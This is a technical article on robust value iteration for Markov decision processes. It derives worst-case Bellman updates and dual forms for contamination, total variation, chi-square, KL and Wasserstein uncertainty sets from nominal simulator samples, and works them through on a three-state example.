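# Robust value iteration from nominal simulator samples

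## What robust value iteration needs and what a nominal simulator supplies

Robust value iteration is an algorithm for sequential decision-making when the model of the environment may be wrong. The user supplies a nominal model and a limit on how far reality may depart from it. The algorithm returns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that performs as well as possible under the least favourable model within that limit. Often the nominal model exists only as a simulator, a program that takes a situation and an action and produces a random next situation. The simulator samples only from the nominal model, so the user has to work out the effects of the least favourable model from those samples.

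### Value iteration with a known model

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states, A actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition kernel P, which gives the probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state is s'. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the state is a patient's health condition and the action is the choice of medication. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

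The value function of a policy gives the expected sum of discounted rewards from each starting state. If rewards are at most 1, this value never exceeds 1/(1−γ). This bound is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The Q-function gives the value Q(s,a) of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. At least one deterministic policy is optimal from every state, and picking the action with the largest Q-value in each state recovers that policy from its Q-function.

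Value iteration finds that Q-function by repeating a single update, the Bellman update:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s'), where V(s') = max over a' of Q(s',a').

The sum runs over next states and equals the expected next value. One sweep applies the update to every state-action pair. The procedure converges because the update is a γ-contraction, meaning that if two tables of Q-values differ by at most d in any entry, they differ by at most γd after one sweep. The update therefore leaves exactly one table unchanged, and each sweep multiplies the distance to that table by at most γ. Chen and colleagues use this to calculate the number of sweeps needed for accuracy ε as (1/(1−γ)) · log(initial error/ε). Starting from a table of zeros with ε = 0.01, that is about 70 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 920 at γ = 0.99. The number of states affects the work per sweep but not the number of sweeps.

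### The worst case and the structure that makes it computable

All of this assumes that P is correct. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report later published in a journal as Iyengar (2005), objected that practitioners estimated the transition probabilities from historical data and then computed an optimal policy as if the estimates were exact, although that policy can be quite sensitive to errors in them. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, made the same objection. More recent work, such as Jiao and Li's *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), puts more weight on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the world in which the policy will run. More data reduces estimation error, but drawing more samples from a simulator doesn't show how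 it differs from the world.

The robust approach replaces the single transition kernel with an uncertainty set U, a collection of kernels close to the nominal kernel P0. The robust value of a policy in state s is its lowest value there over all kernels in U, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest robust value. We can picture this as a game in which the decision maker announces a policy and an adversary who has seen it picks the kernel in U that minimizes the policy's value.

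Whether this game can be solved depends on how the adversary's choices at different state-action pairs constrain each other. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own set U(s,a) of next-state distributions, and the adversary may combine any member of one with any member of another. Iyengar describes rectangularity as a form of independence, in which the adversary's current choice does not limit its later ones. The proof of the robust Bellman equation uses this independence to split a minimum over the present distribution and all future ones into two nested minima, the outer one over the present distribution and the inner one over the future. The inner minimum is by definition the robust value of the next state, so the problem reduces to one step plus a value function, as in an ordinary MDP.

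An s-rectangular set is less restrictive than an (s,a)-rectangular one. It keeps the states independent but lets the adversary share a budget across the actions in each state. A one-step recursion still holds, but the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose two actions are equally good and the adversary has only enough budget to spoil one of them. A decision maker who commits to one action suffers the full damage, while tossing a coin halves the expected damage because the adversary sees the odds but not the outcome. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, randomising has no such benefit, so a deterministic policy suffices.

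Without such structure, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, as a small construction shows. Take n unknown numbers θ1, …, θn between 0 and 1 that must satisfy given linear inequalities. The process enters one of n corridors at random. In corridor i it passes a first gate with probability θi and a second gate with probability 1−θi, and it earns a reward of 1 only after passing both. The value of the policy is then proportional to the sum of the terms θi(1−θi), which is zero exactly when every θi equals 0 or 1. An algorithm that could always compute the adversary's minimum could therefore decide whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution in zeros and ones, which is 0–1 integer programming, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is hard because each θi determines the transition probabilities in two states. A rectangular set removes this dependence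 by letting the adversary choose the probability for each gate separately.

Treating the uncertainty in each state as independent can make a policy more cautious than it needs to be. If one physical quantity, such as the friction of a floor, drives the transitions in many states, a rectangular adversary can choose a slippery floor in one state and a rough one in the next, a combination that can't occur on the real floor. Iyengar concedes that the rectangularity assumption is not always appropriate and calls it particularly troublesome over an infinite horizon, but finds that its effects are not serious when the decision maker uses only stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step.

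Iyengar shares credit for the theory with Nilim and El Ghaoui. In his report, Iyengar acknowledges that they were first with efficient computations for sets based on statistical confidence regions, and claims credit for proving that the recursion gives the robust value.

### The robust Bellman operator

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator changes one term of the ordinary update:

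Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ · min over P in U(s,a) of Σ P(s') · V(s').

It is a γ-contraction too. Take two value functions V and W that differ by at most d in any state, and let p be the distribution in U(s,a) that minimises the expected value of W. The minimum for V cannot exceed the expectation of V under this same p, so

min E[V] − min E[W] ≤ E_p[V] − E_p[W] = E_p[V − W] ≤ d.

Exchanging V and W gives the inequality in the other direction. Taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge a difference either, so two Q-tables that differ by at most d produce value functions that differ by at most d. The factor γ then completes the argument. (If U(s,a) has no exact minimiser, a near-minimiser works too.) In *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013) make the same comparison in a weighted average norm, which suits approximate value functions. They have to assume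 that no kernel in the set gives any transition much more probability than the kernel that generated the data, a condition that isn't needed with the largest-difference norm.

Robust value iteration therefore has the same bound on the number of sweeps as ordinary value iteration, which is still 70 at γ = 0.9. The only extra difficulty is computing the minimum in each update.

### Why nominal draws miss the target

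Ordinary value iteration can use samples from P0 when P0 itself is unknown. If the simulator draws a next state s' from P0(·|s,a), then V(s') is an unbiased estimate of the expected next value, and averaging over more draws makes the estimate as accurate as needed. Q-learning relies on this fact to learn Q-values directly from observed transitions.

The robust target is the smallest expected next value over U(s,a), and the distribution that attains it is generally not P0. Jiao and Li point out that the value of an observed next state therefore estimates the nominal update and generally not the robust one. They add that the worst distribution depends on the value function, which value iteration changes at every sweep, so a worst case computed once does not stay the worst case.

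An MDP with only three states is enough to show both effects. Suppose the states have current values 10, 6 and 0, which span the full possible range when γ = 0.9, and a state-action pair leads to them with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The nominal mean of the next value is 0.5·10 + 0.4·6 + 0.1·0 = 7.4. The mean of the squares is 64.4, so the variance is 64.4 − 7.4² = 9.64 and the standard deviation is about 3.1.

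Now suppose the adversary can move up to 0.1 of probability from any states to any others. The most damaging move is from the state with value 10 to the state with value 0, which lowers the mean to 6.4. If these values are provisional and the next sweep raises the third state's value from 0 to 8, the second state becomes the worst, and the adversary moves the probability there instead.

| Next-state probabilities | Mean when values are 10, 6, 0 | Mean when values are 10, 6, 8 |
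|---|---|---|
| Nominal: 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Worst for the first values: 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Worst for the revised values: 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

Someone who kept the old worst distribution after the revision would use 8.0 where the correct figure is 7.8.

The average of sampled next values converges to 7.4, not 6.4. Its standard error falls from 0.31 with 100 draws to 0.03 with 10,000, but the bias of 1 remains. Taking the smallest sampled value instead gives an estimate that is too low. Fifty draws include the state worth 0 with probability above 99 per cent, and the estimate is then 0, which is correct only for an adversary with no limits.

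The draws are still useful because they can be used to estimate P0, and the uncertainty set is centred on P0. Suppose 1,000 draws land in the three states 507, 391 and 102 times. The plain average is 7.416. Moving 0.1 of the estimated probability from the best state to the worst gives 6.416, which differs from the true robust value by 0.016 instead of about 1. The worst-case distribution is obvious for a set this simple, but finding it for other sets requires a dual form, which rewrites the minimum over distributions as a maximisation over one or two numbers that involves only nominal expectations.

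### Three kinds of access to the nominal kernel

How easy it is to obtain such counts depends on the form of access. The most convenient form is a generative model, which Chen and colleagues trace to Kearns and Singh (1999). The user can choose any state-action pair and draw independent next states from it as many times as desired. Exploration is therefore not a problem, and 1,000 draws at a given pair take 1,000 calls. Chen and colleagues consider robust MDPs only in this setting because, they say, it already shows the main differences from ordinary MDPs.

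A single trajectory is harder to work with because the learner cannot choose which state-action pairs it observes. The process continues from its last state under a fixed behaviour policy, so a pair that accounts for one step in a thousand needs about a million steps to yield 1,000 draws. Successive observations are also dependent, so analyses such as Jiao and Li's have to include the mixing time, the number of steps until the state depends little on where the process started. A simulator that can restart only from a fixed initial state also gives this kind of access, in many short trajectories. This access rules out some algorithms. Jiao and Li note that an earlier memory-saving method gathers a large batch at one pair, updates that entry and discards the batch before moving on, which is impossible if the learner cannot choose the pair.

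A learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect more data. A different policy generated the dataset, and state-action pairs that policy avoided may be rare or missing. Computation cannot replace the missing samples, so offline methods have to account for these gaps in addition to any robustness the user wants.

These forms of access differ in which state-action pairs the learner observes. In all three, the next state is drawn from P0, so even a generative model, which can be queried at any state-action pair, never samples from the adversary's kernel. Chen and colleagues write that, in the generative case, data collection is the same as in standard reinforcement learning and only the performance criterion changes.

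### Where error enters

A method that works from nominal samples uses a surrogate operator, an update that can be computed from nominal quantities and that equals or approximates the robust Bellman operator. If the surrogate is only approximate, extra draws cannot remove the resulting error. The plain average is an extreme case, with a permanent error of 1 in the example. Every sweep repeats the error, so it can build up over the effective horizon.

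The second error comes from estimating the surrogate with finitely many draws. In the ordinary update, this error is linear in the difference between P0 and the observed frequencies. Chen and colleagues explain that in the robust update the same difference first passes through the minimisation, which can make it much larger, depending on the shape of the uncertainty set. A robust MDP may therefore need more draws than an ordinary one.

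The third error comes from stopping the iteration after k sweeps, and it is at most γ^k times the initial error. If the learner has stored the observed frequencies, this error is the easiest of the three to reduce, because further sweeps reuse the same draws and require only computing time.

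## Choosing the uncertainty set and rewriting the worst case as a nominal expectation

Most research on robust MDPs uses one of five kinds of uncertainty set: contamination, total variation, chi-square, Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Wasserstein. The choice determines which errors in the simulator the policy guards against and how much work each update takes.

Computing the minimum directly means choosing S probabilities for every state-action pair in every sweep. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each sweep requires solving 10,000 minimization problems with 1,000 unknowns each. Chen and colleagues instead use dual forms that need a search over only one number, the dual variable. Any trial value gives a result at or below the true minimum, and the best trial value gives the minimum itself. Stopping the search early can therefore make the update underestimate the worst-case value slightly but never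 overestimate it, as long as the nominal expectations are exact.

E0[·] is the average over next states drawn from the nominal kernel at the given state-action pair, and V_min is the lowest value in the whole value table. In the three-state example (values 10, 6 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), E0[V] = 7.4 and V_min = 0.

### Contamination

The contamination set with radius R contains every distribution of the form (1−R)·P0 + R·q, where q can be any distribution over the states. With probability 1−R the next state follows the simulator, and with probability R the adversary picks it. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as nature perturbing the transition arbitrarily with a small probability, and cites Huber's work in robust statistics from 1965 as an early use. The adversary does best by always picking the state with the lowest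 value, so

min E[V] = (1−R)·E0[V] + R·V_min.

This formula has no dual variable, and its only nominal expectation is the plain mean. In the example with R = 0.1, it gives 0.9·7.4 + 0.1·0 = 6.66. Finding V_min takes one pass through the value table per sweep, and all state-action pairs share the result.

The formula is linear in P0, so a single draw s' from P0 gives an unbiased estimate of it, (1−R)·V(s') + R·V_min. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, introduced this estimate for costs, where the adversary maximises and V_max replaces V_min. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the reward version above.

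The set is less useful than this convenience suggests. Inserting the formula into the robust Bellman update gives

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ(1−R)·E0[V] + γR·V_min.

The last term is the same for every state-action pair, so it shifts all values equally and doesn't change which action is best. The rest is the ordinary update for the nominal model with discount factor γ(1−R). With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the robust policy is the optimal non-robust policy for a discount factor of 0.891, and the effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about 9. Contamination therefore shortens the planning horizon but adds no penalty for actions whose outcomes vary widely.

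### Total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Moving 0.1 of probability from one state to another changes two entries by 0.1 each, so the half makes the distance equal to the amount moved. The radius σ is therefore the most probability that the adversary may move. Some definitions omit the half, which doubles the radius for the same set.

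As in the earlier example, the worst distribution moves probability from the highest-value states to the lowest-value state. To turn this into a nominal expectation, pick any cap α between the lowest and highest values. Moving one unit of probability from state s' to the worst state loses V(s') − V_min, and

V(s') − V_min ≤ max(V(s') − α, 0) + (α − V_min).

The adversary cannot take more than P0(s') from state s' or more than σ in total. The whole loss is therefore at most E0[max(V − α, 0)] + σ(α − V_min). Subtracting this bound from E0[V] and choosing the best cap gives the dual form that Chen and colleagues take from Iyengar:

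min E[V] = max over α of { E0[min(V, α)] − σ·(α − V_min) }.

The bound is exact when α is the value at which the adversary runs out of budget, having removed all the probability from states with values above α and none from states with values below it. The dual variable α caps the value function, and we must estimate the mean of the capped value from the nominal samples.

In the example with σ = 0.1, a cap of 10 gives 7.4 − 1 = 6.4 and a cap of 6 gives 5.4 − 0.6 = 4.8, so the dual matches the worst case of 6.4 found earlier. Increasing the radius to σ = 0.6 changes the best cap from 10 to 6, since a cap of 10 now gives 1.4 and a cap of 6 gives 1.8. The worst case is indeed 1.8, because the adversary removes all the probability from the state worth 10 and another 0.1 from the state worth 6, leaving 0.3 there.

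The search takes little computation because the expression is piecewise linear in α, with corners only at the values of the states. Every state-action pair uses the same value table, so each sweep sorts the table once, then makes one pass over each pair's possible next states.

Wang and Zou point out that a contamination set lies inside the total variation ball with the same radius. This makes total variation the more conservative choice, since enlarging a set can only lower the minimum over it, but they conclude the opposite. In the example, the worst-case expectation is 6.4 for total variation and 6.66 for contamination. The contamination adversary has to remove a tenth of each state's probability, including 0.01 from the state worth 0, which doesn't lower the expectation. The total variation adversary can take the entire 0.1 from the state worth 10.

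### Chi-square

The chi-square set with radius ρ contains the distributions P for which the sum of (P(s') − P0(s'))²/P0(s') is at most ρ. Because of the division by P0(s'), a change of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the sum at a state with nominal probability 0.001, but only 0.0002 at a state with nominal probability 0.5.

The worst case follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let L(s') = P(s')/P0(s') be the factor by which the adversary rescales each probability. The constraint then says that E0[(L−1)²] ≤ ρ, and the change in the mean is

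E_P[V] − E0[V] = E0[(L−1)·(V − E0[V])] ≥ −√(ρ·Var0(V)),

where Var0 is the variance under the nominal distribution. The example has variance 9.64, so ρ = 0.1 gives 7.4 − √0.964 = 6.42. The rescaling that attains this bound is linear in the value, L = 1 − √(ρ/Var0(V))·(V − E0[V]). It produces the probabilities 0.368, 0.457 and 0.175, whose mean is again 6.42.

When the radius is large, this linear rescaling would make some probabilities negative. In the example this happens above ρ ≈ 1.43, where the probability of the state worth 10 reaches zero. The dual form in Chen and colleagues handles this case with a cap, as in total variation:

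min E[V] = max over α of { E0[min(V, α)] − √(ρ·Var0(min(V, α))) }.

At ρ = 4, the formula without a cap gives 1.19, which is too low. The best cap is about 6.8 and gives the correct minimum of 1.86. Computing this minimum requires estimating two nominal expectations from the draws, the mean of the capped value and the mean of its square. As the cap α increases, the expression rises to a single peak and then falls, so bisection finds the best cap.

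*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) defines the modified chi-square divergence with an extra factor of one half, so a radius of 0.05 there gives the same set as ρ = 0.1 here.

### KL and the exponential tilt

The KL divergence of q from P0 is Σ q(s')·log(q(s')/P0(s')), and the KL set with radius δ contains every distribution q whose divergence from P0 is at most δ. The adversary chooses q to minimise Σ q(s')V(s'), subject to this limit and to the probabilities summing to 1. Deriving the dual form takes five steps.

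1. Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the divergence limit and a multiplier η to the sum condition. The Lagrangian is Σ q·V + λ(Σ q·log(q/P0) − δ) + η(1 − Σ q).

2. Set the derivative with respect to q(s') to zero. This gives V(s') + λ·log(q(s')/P0(s')) + λ − η = 0, and therefore q(s') = P0(s')·exp(−V(s')/λ)·exp(η/λ − 1).

3. The last factor is the same for every state, so the sum condition fixes it. It must equal 1/Z, where Z = E0[exp(−V/λ)]. Hence

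   q(s') = P0(s')·exp(−V(s')/λ) / Z.

4. Insert this q into the Lagrangian. Since log(q/P0) = −V/λ − log Z, the terms containing V cancel and leave −λ·log Z − λδ.

5. Maximise over λ. The problem is convex and P0 satisfies the divergence limit with room to spare, so the maximum equals the adversary's minimum:

   min E[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ·log E0[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ }.

Step 3 shows that the worst distribution is an exponential tilt of the nominal one. The tilt multiplies each nominal probability by a weight that shrinks exponentially with the state's value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) run robust value iteration with this dual in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*.

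The dual variable λ is the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence, and a smaller λ leads to a stronger tilt. Three trial values of λ for the example show how the search works.

| λ | Tilted probabilities | KL divergence from nominal | Mean under the tilt | Dual value at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.433, 0.424, 0.143 | 0.013 | 6.88 | 6.15 |
| 10.81 | 0.376, 0.435, 0.189 | 0.050 | 6.37 | 6.37 |
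| 5 | 0.235, 0.418, 0.347 | 0.273 | 4.86 | 5.97 |

At λ = 20, the tilted distribution's divergence from the nominal one is less than half of δ = 0.05, and at λ = 5 it exceeds δ. At λ = 10.81 the divergence equals δ, and the dual value equals the mean of V under the tilted distribution. As a check, E0[exp(−V/10.81)] = 0.5279, so the dual value is −10.81·log(0.5279) − 10.81·0.05 = 6.91 − 0.54 = 6.37. Because the dual is concave in λ, a standard one-dimensional search needs only a few dozen trial values, each requiring one exponential per possible next state. Fixing λ in advance and dropping δ replaces the limit on divergence with a penalty on it.

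KL with δ = 0.05 and chi-square with ρ = 0.1 give similar answers, 6.37 and 6.42. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains why. When the radius is small, the standard deviation determines the worst-case loss for smooth divergences of this family. The loss is about √(2δ·Var0(V)) for KL and √(ρ·Var0(V)) for chi-square, and both equal 0.98 in the example. The KL result is slightly lower because exponential weights put more probability on the worst state than linear weights do (0.189 instead of 0.175).

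Low-value states contribute disproportionately to E0[exp(−V/λ)], the nominal expectation to be estimated. The state worth 0 accounts for a tenth of the draws, but for 19 per cent of this expectation at λ = 10.81 and 35 per cent at λ = 5. An estimate from a sample that misses such a state can therefore be badly wrong, which is why the minimum positive probability p_min appears in the sample complexity of KL sets. Averaging exp(−V/λ) over the draws gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation, but minus the logarithm of this estimate is too high on average, so for a fixed λ the estimated worst case is somewhat optimistic.

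Wang and colleagues show that the robust problem becomes a worst-path problem when δ is at least log(1/p_min). The adversary can then put all the probability on the worst next state that the simulator can reach. For the example pair taken alone, this happens once δ reaches log 10 ≈ 2.3.

Other divergences follow the same derivation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, state the dual for any divergence that averages a convex function f of the ratio P/P0:

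min E[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η − λρ − λ·E0[f*((η − V)/λ)] }.

Here ρ is the radius of the uncertainty set under the divergence that f defines, and f*(t) is the largest value of s·t − f(s) over all s. The multipliers λ and η have the same roles as in the KL derivation. There, η could be eliminated by hand, but in general both must be found numerically. With stored frequencies, this is a small convex problem. Adjusting λ and η by stochastic gradient steps, one draw at a time, is harder because the gradients of this dual are unbounded, so Yang and colleagues switch to a divergence penalty.

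### Wasserstein

Unlike the sets above, a Wasserstein set takes account of how far apart states are, using a distance d(x,y) that the user supplies. Turning P0 into P requires moving probability between states, and moving an amount m from x to y adds m·d(x,y) to a total. The Wasserstein distance between P0 and P is the smallest possible total, and the set contains every distribution within distance w of P0.

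Its dual follows from putting a price λ on each unit of distance. Once the price is fixed, the adversary can decide separately for each nominal next state s' where to send the probability, and the best destination y minimises V(y) + λ·d(s',y). Hence

min E[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E0[ min over y of (V(y) + λ·d(s',y)) ] − λw }.

The nominal expectation is the mean of an adjusted value. For each next state, the adjusted value is the minimum, over the states reachable from it, of the reached state's value plus a penalty for moving there.

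Suppose the three states of the example lie on a line in order of value, one unit apart, and w = 0.1. Moving probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 6 loses 4 per unit of distance, moving it from 10 to 0 loses 5, and moving it from 6 to 0 loses 6. The adversary therefore moves 0.1 from the middle state to the worst one, and the mean falls to 6.8. At λ = 6, no move reduces value by more than its penalty, so the adjusted values are still 10, 6 and 0, and the dual also gives 7.4 − 0.6 = 6.8. If all distinct states were one unit apart, the Wasserstein set would be the same as the total variation set and the worst-case mean would be 6.4.

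This inner problem takes the most computation of the five. Each trial value of λ requires comparing every possible next state with every possible destination, which takes up to S² operations per state-action pair. The method also needs a distance between states, and there is no natural choice when the states are only labels.

### Which next states the adversary can use

In the running example, the simulator can reach the worst state, which is worth 0. Another state-action pair in the same MDP shows what happens when it can't. This pair leads to the state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to the state worth 6 with probability 0.4, so its nominal mean is 8.4.

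| Set and radius | Worst case, running example | Worst case, second pair | Lowest possible for the second pair at any radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, R = 0.1 | 6.66 | 7.56 | 0 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 6.40 | 7.40 | 0 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | 6.42 | 7.78 | 6 |
| KL, δ = 0.05 | 6.37 | 7.77 | 6 |
| Wasserstein on a line, w = 0.1 | 6.80 | 7.80 | 0 |

The KL and chi-square adversaries can only reweight the next states that the simulator produces from this pair, so the worst-case value stays at or above 6 for any radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives the general rule. KL, chi-square and total variation are all φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the ratio s = P/P0 under the nominal distribution. If P puts probability on a state where P0 is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the growth of φ at large s determines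 whether the divergence is finite. KL uses s·log s − s + 1 and chi-square uses (s−1)², which both grow faster than linearly, so any probability on an unreachable state makes the divergence infinite. Total variation uses ½|s−1|, which grows linearly, so the divergence stays finite.

According to the 2019 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, total variation can both "suppress" scenarios (remove outcomes) and "pop" them (introduce new ones), while KL can only suppress them. KL removes outcomes completely only at the largest radii. At smaller radii, the exponential tilt leaves every reachable state with some probability.

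The order of the two distributions also matters. Exchanging P and P0 in the KL divergence produces a set that Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood set. Distributions in this set can include next states that are impossible under the nominal distribution, but they must give positive probability to every next state that is possible under it. Exchanging P and P0 in the chi-square divergence has the same effect. Anyone using a library function for the divergence therefore has to check the order of its arguments.

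For total variation and contamination, the program can read V_min, the value of the worst state, from the value table, because value iteration computes a value for every state. This works even if the simulator never moves to that state from (s,a). Taking the minimum over observed next states instead changes the problem to one with what Kuhn and colleagues call a restricted set, which forbids new outcomes. It also makes the answer depend on which states happen to be drawn, since a state with nominal probability 0.001 is missing from 1,000 draws about 37 per cent of the time.

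In the extreme case of a deterministic simulator, each state-action pair leads to exactly one next state. The KL and chi-square sets allow only distributions supported on that state, so they contain only the nominal kernel, and robust value iteration returns the non-robust policy at every radius. Anyone who wants a robust policy from such a simulator has to add noise to it or choose another uncertainty set.

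### Matching the set to the likely error

KL and chi-square sets suit a simulator that has the right outcomes but the wrong frequencies, such as a robot model in which the wheels slip too rarely. For protection against rare disasters, the choice of set matters more than the running example suggests. A chi-square set with ρ = 0.1 and a KL set with δ = 0.05 gave nearly the same worst case there, but if an event has a nominal probability of 0.001, the chi-square set can raise that probability to 0.011 and the KL set can raise it to 0.023. A total variation set with σ = 0.1 can raise it to 0.101.

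Total variation and contamination can represent outcomes that the simulator may leave out, such as a fall down a staircase that nobody modelled. But both allow the adversary to move probability from any state to the worst state in the entire problem, even if that transition is impossible. A warehouse robot's policy can then give up reward to guard against a fall down a staircase at the other end of the building. A user who knows which next states are physically possible from each state-action pair can reduce this problem by taking V_min over those states only. The formulas still hold if the list for each pair includes every next state that the simulator can reach from it. For contamination, this change also makes the last term of the update depend on the state-action pair, so the set no longer reduces to a smaller discount factor.

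An outcome in the simulator may never occur in reality. For example, a door that opens with probability 0.3 in the simulator may actually be locked. A total variation set covers this case once σ reaches 0.3. A chi-square set needs ρ of at least 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, and a KL set needs δ of at least −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36. A contamination set keeps at least 1−R of each nominal probability, so it cannot remove the transition at any radius R below 1.

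Wasserstein sets suit errors in position, such as a robot arm that stops a centimetre away from where the simulator puts it. They allow next states that the simulator never produces, but moving probability to a more distant state uses more of the radius, so a small radius allows only a tiny probability of a jump across the warehouse. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that sets such as KL leave out too many relevant distributions. In a numerical test, it found the worst-case distribution from a Wasserstein set more realistic than the one from a φ-divergence set. This is modest evidence for robust MDPs, because the test concerned stochastic optimisation and the result depends on a meaningful distance between states.

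Radii are not comparable across different kinds of sets, so a user who switches sets has to choose the radius again. Pinsker's inequality, which Wang and Zou use to relate KL to total variation, gives a rough conversion because it bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2). A KL set with δ = 0.05 therefore fits inside a total variation set with σ = 0.158. In the running example, the worst case is 5.82 over that larger set and 6.37 over the KL set, so converting a radius this way can make the policy considerably more cautious.

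## Replacing the worst case with a penalty on the value function

For a chi-square set with a small radius ρ, the worst case is the nominal mean minus √(ρ·variance), so there is no dual variable to search over. Other sets allow a similar shortcut, in which the robust update is the nominal update minus a value penalty that grows with the spread of the next-state values. The penalty is exact for sets defined by a norm if the radius is small enough, but for KL sets it is an approximation whose error grows with the radius.

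### Twice-regularised MDPs

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already regularise the Bellman update by subtracting a penalty, usually to stop the policy from settling on one action too early. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) connected regularisation to robustness in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. Suppose the adversary can't change the transitions but can change the rewards in a state by a vector of length at most α. The worst change lowers the expected reward by α‖π_s‖, where π_s is the vector of action probabilities and ‖π_s‖ is its Euclidean length. This length is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and 0.5 for one that picks uniformly among four, so the uniform policy loses half as much.

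Derman and colleagues also recover the widely used entropy bonus as a worst case over rewards, but they need an odd reward set. The set depends on the policy, and every reward in it for action a is at least log(1/π(a)) above the nominal one, so even the lowest reward is no lower than the nominal reward.

Uncertain transitions lead to a second penalty, this time on the value function. An MDP with both penalties is what Derman and colleagues call a twice-regularised MDP. In the (s,a)-rectangular case, the adversary adds a noise vector c to the nominal next-state probabilities, and the L_p norm of c, (Σ|c(s')|^p)^(1/p), may not exceed β. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. Hölder's inequality bounds |Σ c·V| by ‖c‖_p·‖V‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some noise vector attains the bound. The worst case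 is therefore

min E[V] = E0[V] − β‖V‖_q.

For L1 noise, q is infinite and ‖V‖_q is the largest absolute value in the table. In the running example (values 10, 6 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), an L1 radius of 0.2 should match a total variation radius of 0.1, because the L1 norm counts moved probability twice. The total variation worst case was 6.4, a loss of 1.0, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.2·10 = 2.0 and a worst case of 5.4.

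The difference arises because the noise vectors in this set need not sum to zero. The worst one subtracts 0.2 from the probability of the state worth 10 without adding it to any other state, which leaves probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 that sum to 0.8. It is as if the process ended with probability 0.2 and earned nothing afterwards.

The size of this penalty also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. With γ = 0.9, adding 10 to every reward adds 100 to every state's value in an ordinary MDP and leaves the best policy unchanged. With values of 110, 106 and 100, the penalty would be 22 instead of 2, although the differences between the values are the same.

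### The corrected penalty

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, called the earlier set unrealistic and required the noise to sum to zero. The update then becomes

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ·E0[V] − γβ·κ_q(V), where κ_q(V) = min over ω of ‖V − ω‖_q.

κ_q(V) is the distance, in the L_q norm, from the value table to the nearest constant table. It is zero when all states have the same value, and adding the same number to every value doesn't change it. If the rewards are uncertain, the update also subtracts the largest possible reduction in r(s,a).

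Kumar and colleagues prove the result with Lagrange multipliers, but Hölder's inequality gives a shorter proof. Because the noise sums to zero, subtracting any constant ω from V leaves Σ c·V unchanged. Hence

Σ c·V = Σ c·(V − ω) ≥ −‖c‖_p·‖V − ω‖_q ≥ −β‖V − ω‖_q.

This lower bound holds for every ω and is tightest when ω is the constant nearest to V, so the adversary can lower the mean by at most β·κ_q(V).

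Some noise reaches the bound. For q strictly between 1 and infinity, let ω be the constant nearest to V in the L_q norm, and let c(s') have magnitude proportional to |V(s') − ω|^(q−1), with a negative sign for states worth more than ω and a positive sign for states worth less. When c is scaled so that its L_p norm is β, Hölder's inequality holds with equality. The noise also sums to zero, because this is the condition we get by setting the derivative of ‖V − ω‖_q with respect to ω to zero. In the L1 case, the adversary reaches the bound by moving β/2 of probability from the best state to the worst. The L∞ case is also easy to check by hand.

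| Norm of the noise | κ_q(V) | κ_q in the example | Radius β | Penalty | Worst probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Half the gap between highest and lowest value | 5 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.200 |
| L2 | Square root of the summed squared distances from the plain average | 7.12 | 0.141 | 1.01 | 0.407, 0.387, 0.206 |
| L∞ | Summed distances from the median | 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.200 |

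The L1 penalty is now 1.0, which agrees with the total variation result. The L2 row uses the plain average, (10 + 6 + 0)/3 = 5.33, rather than the nominal mean of 7.4. Kumar and colleagues call κ_q a variance function, but it weights every state in the table equally, however likely the simulator is to visit it. For norms other than these three, a binary search finds the nearest constant.

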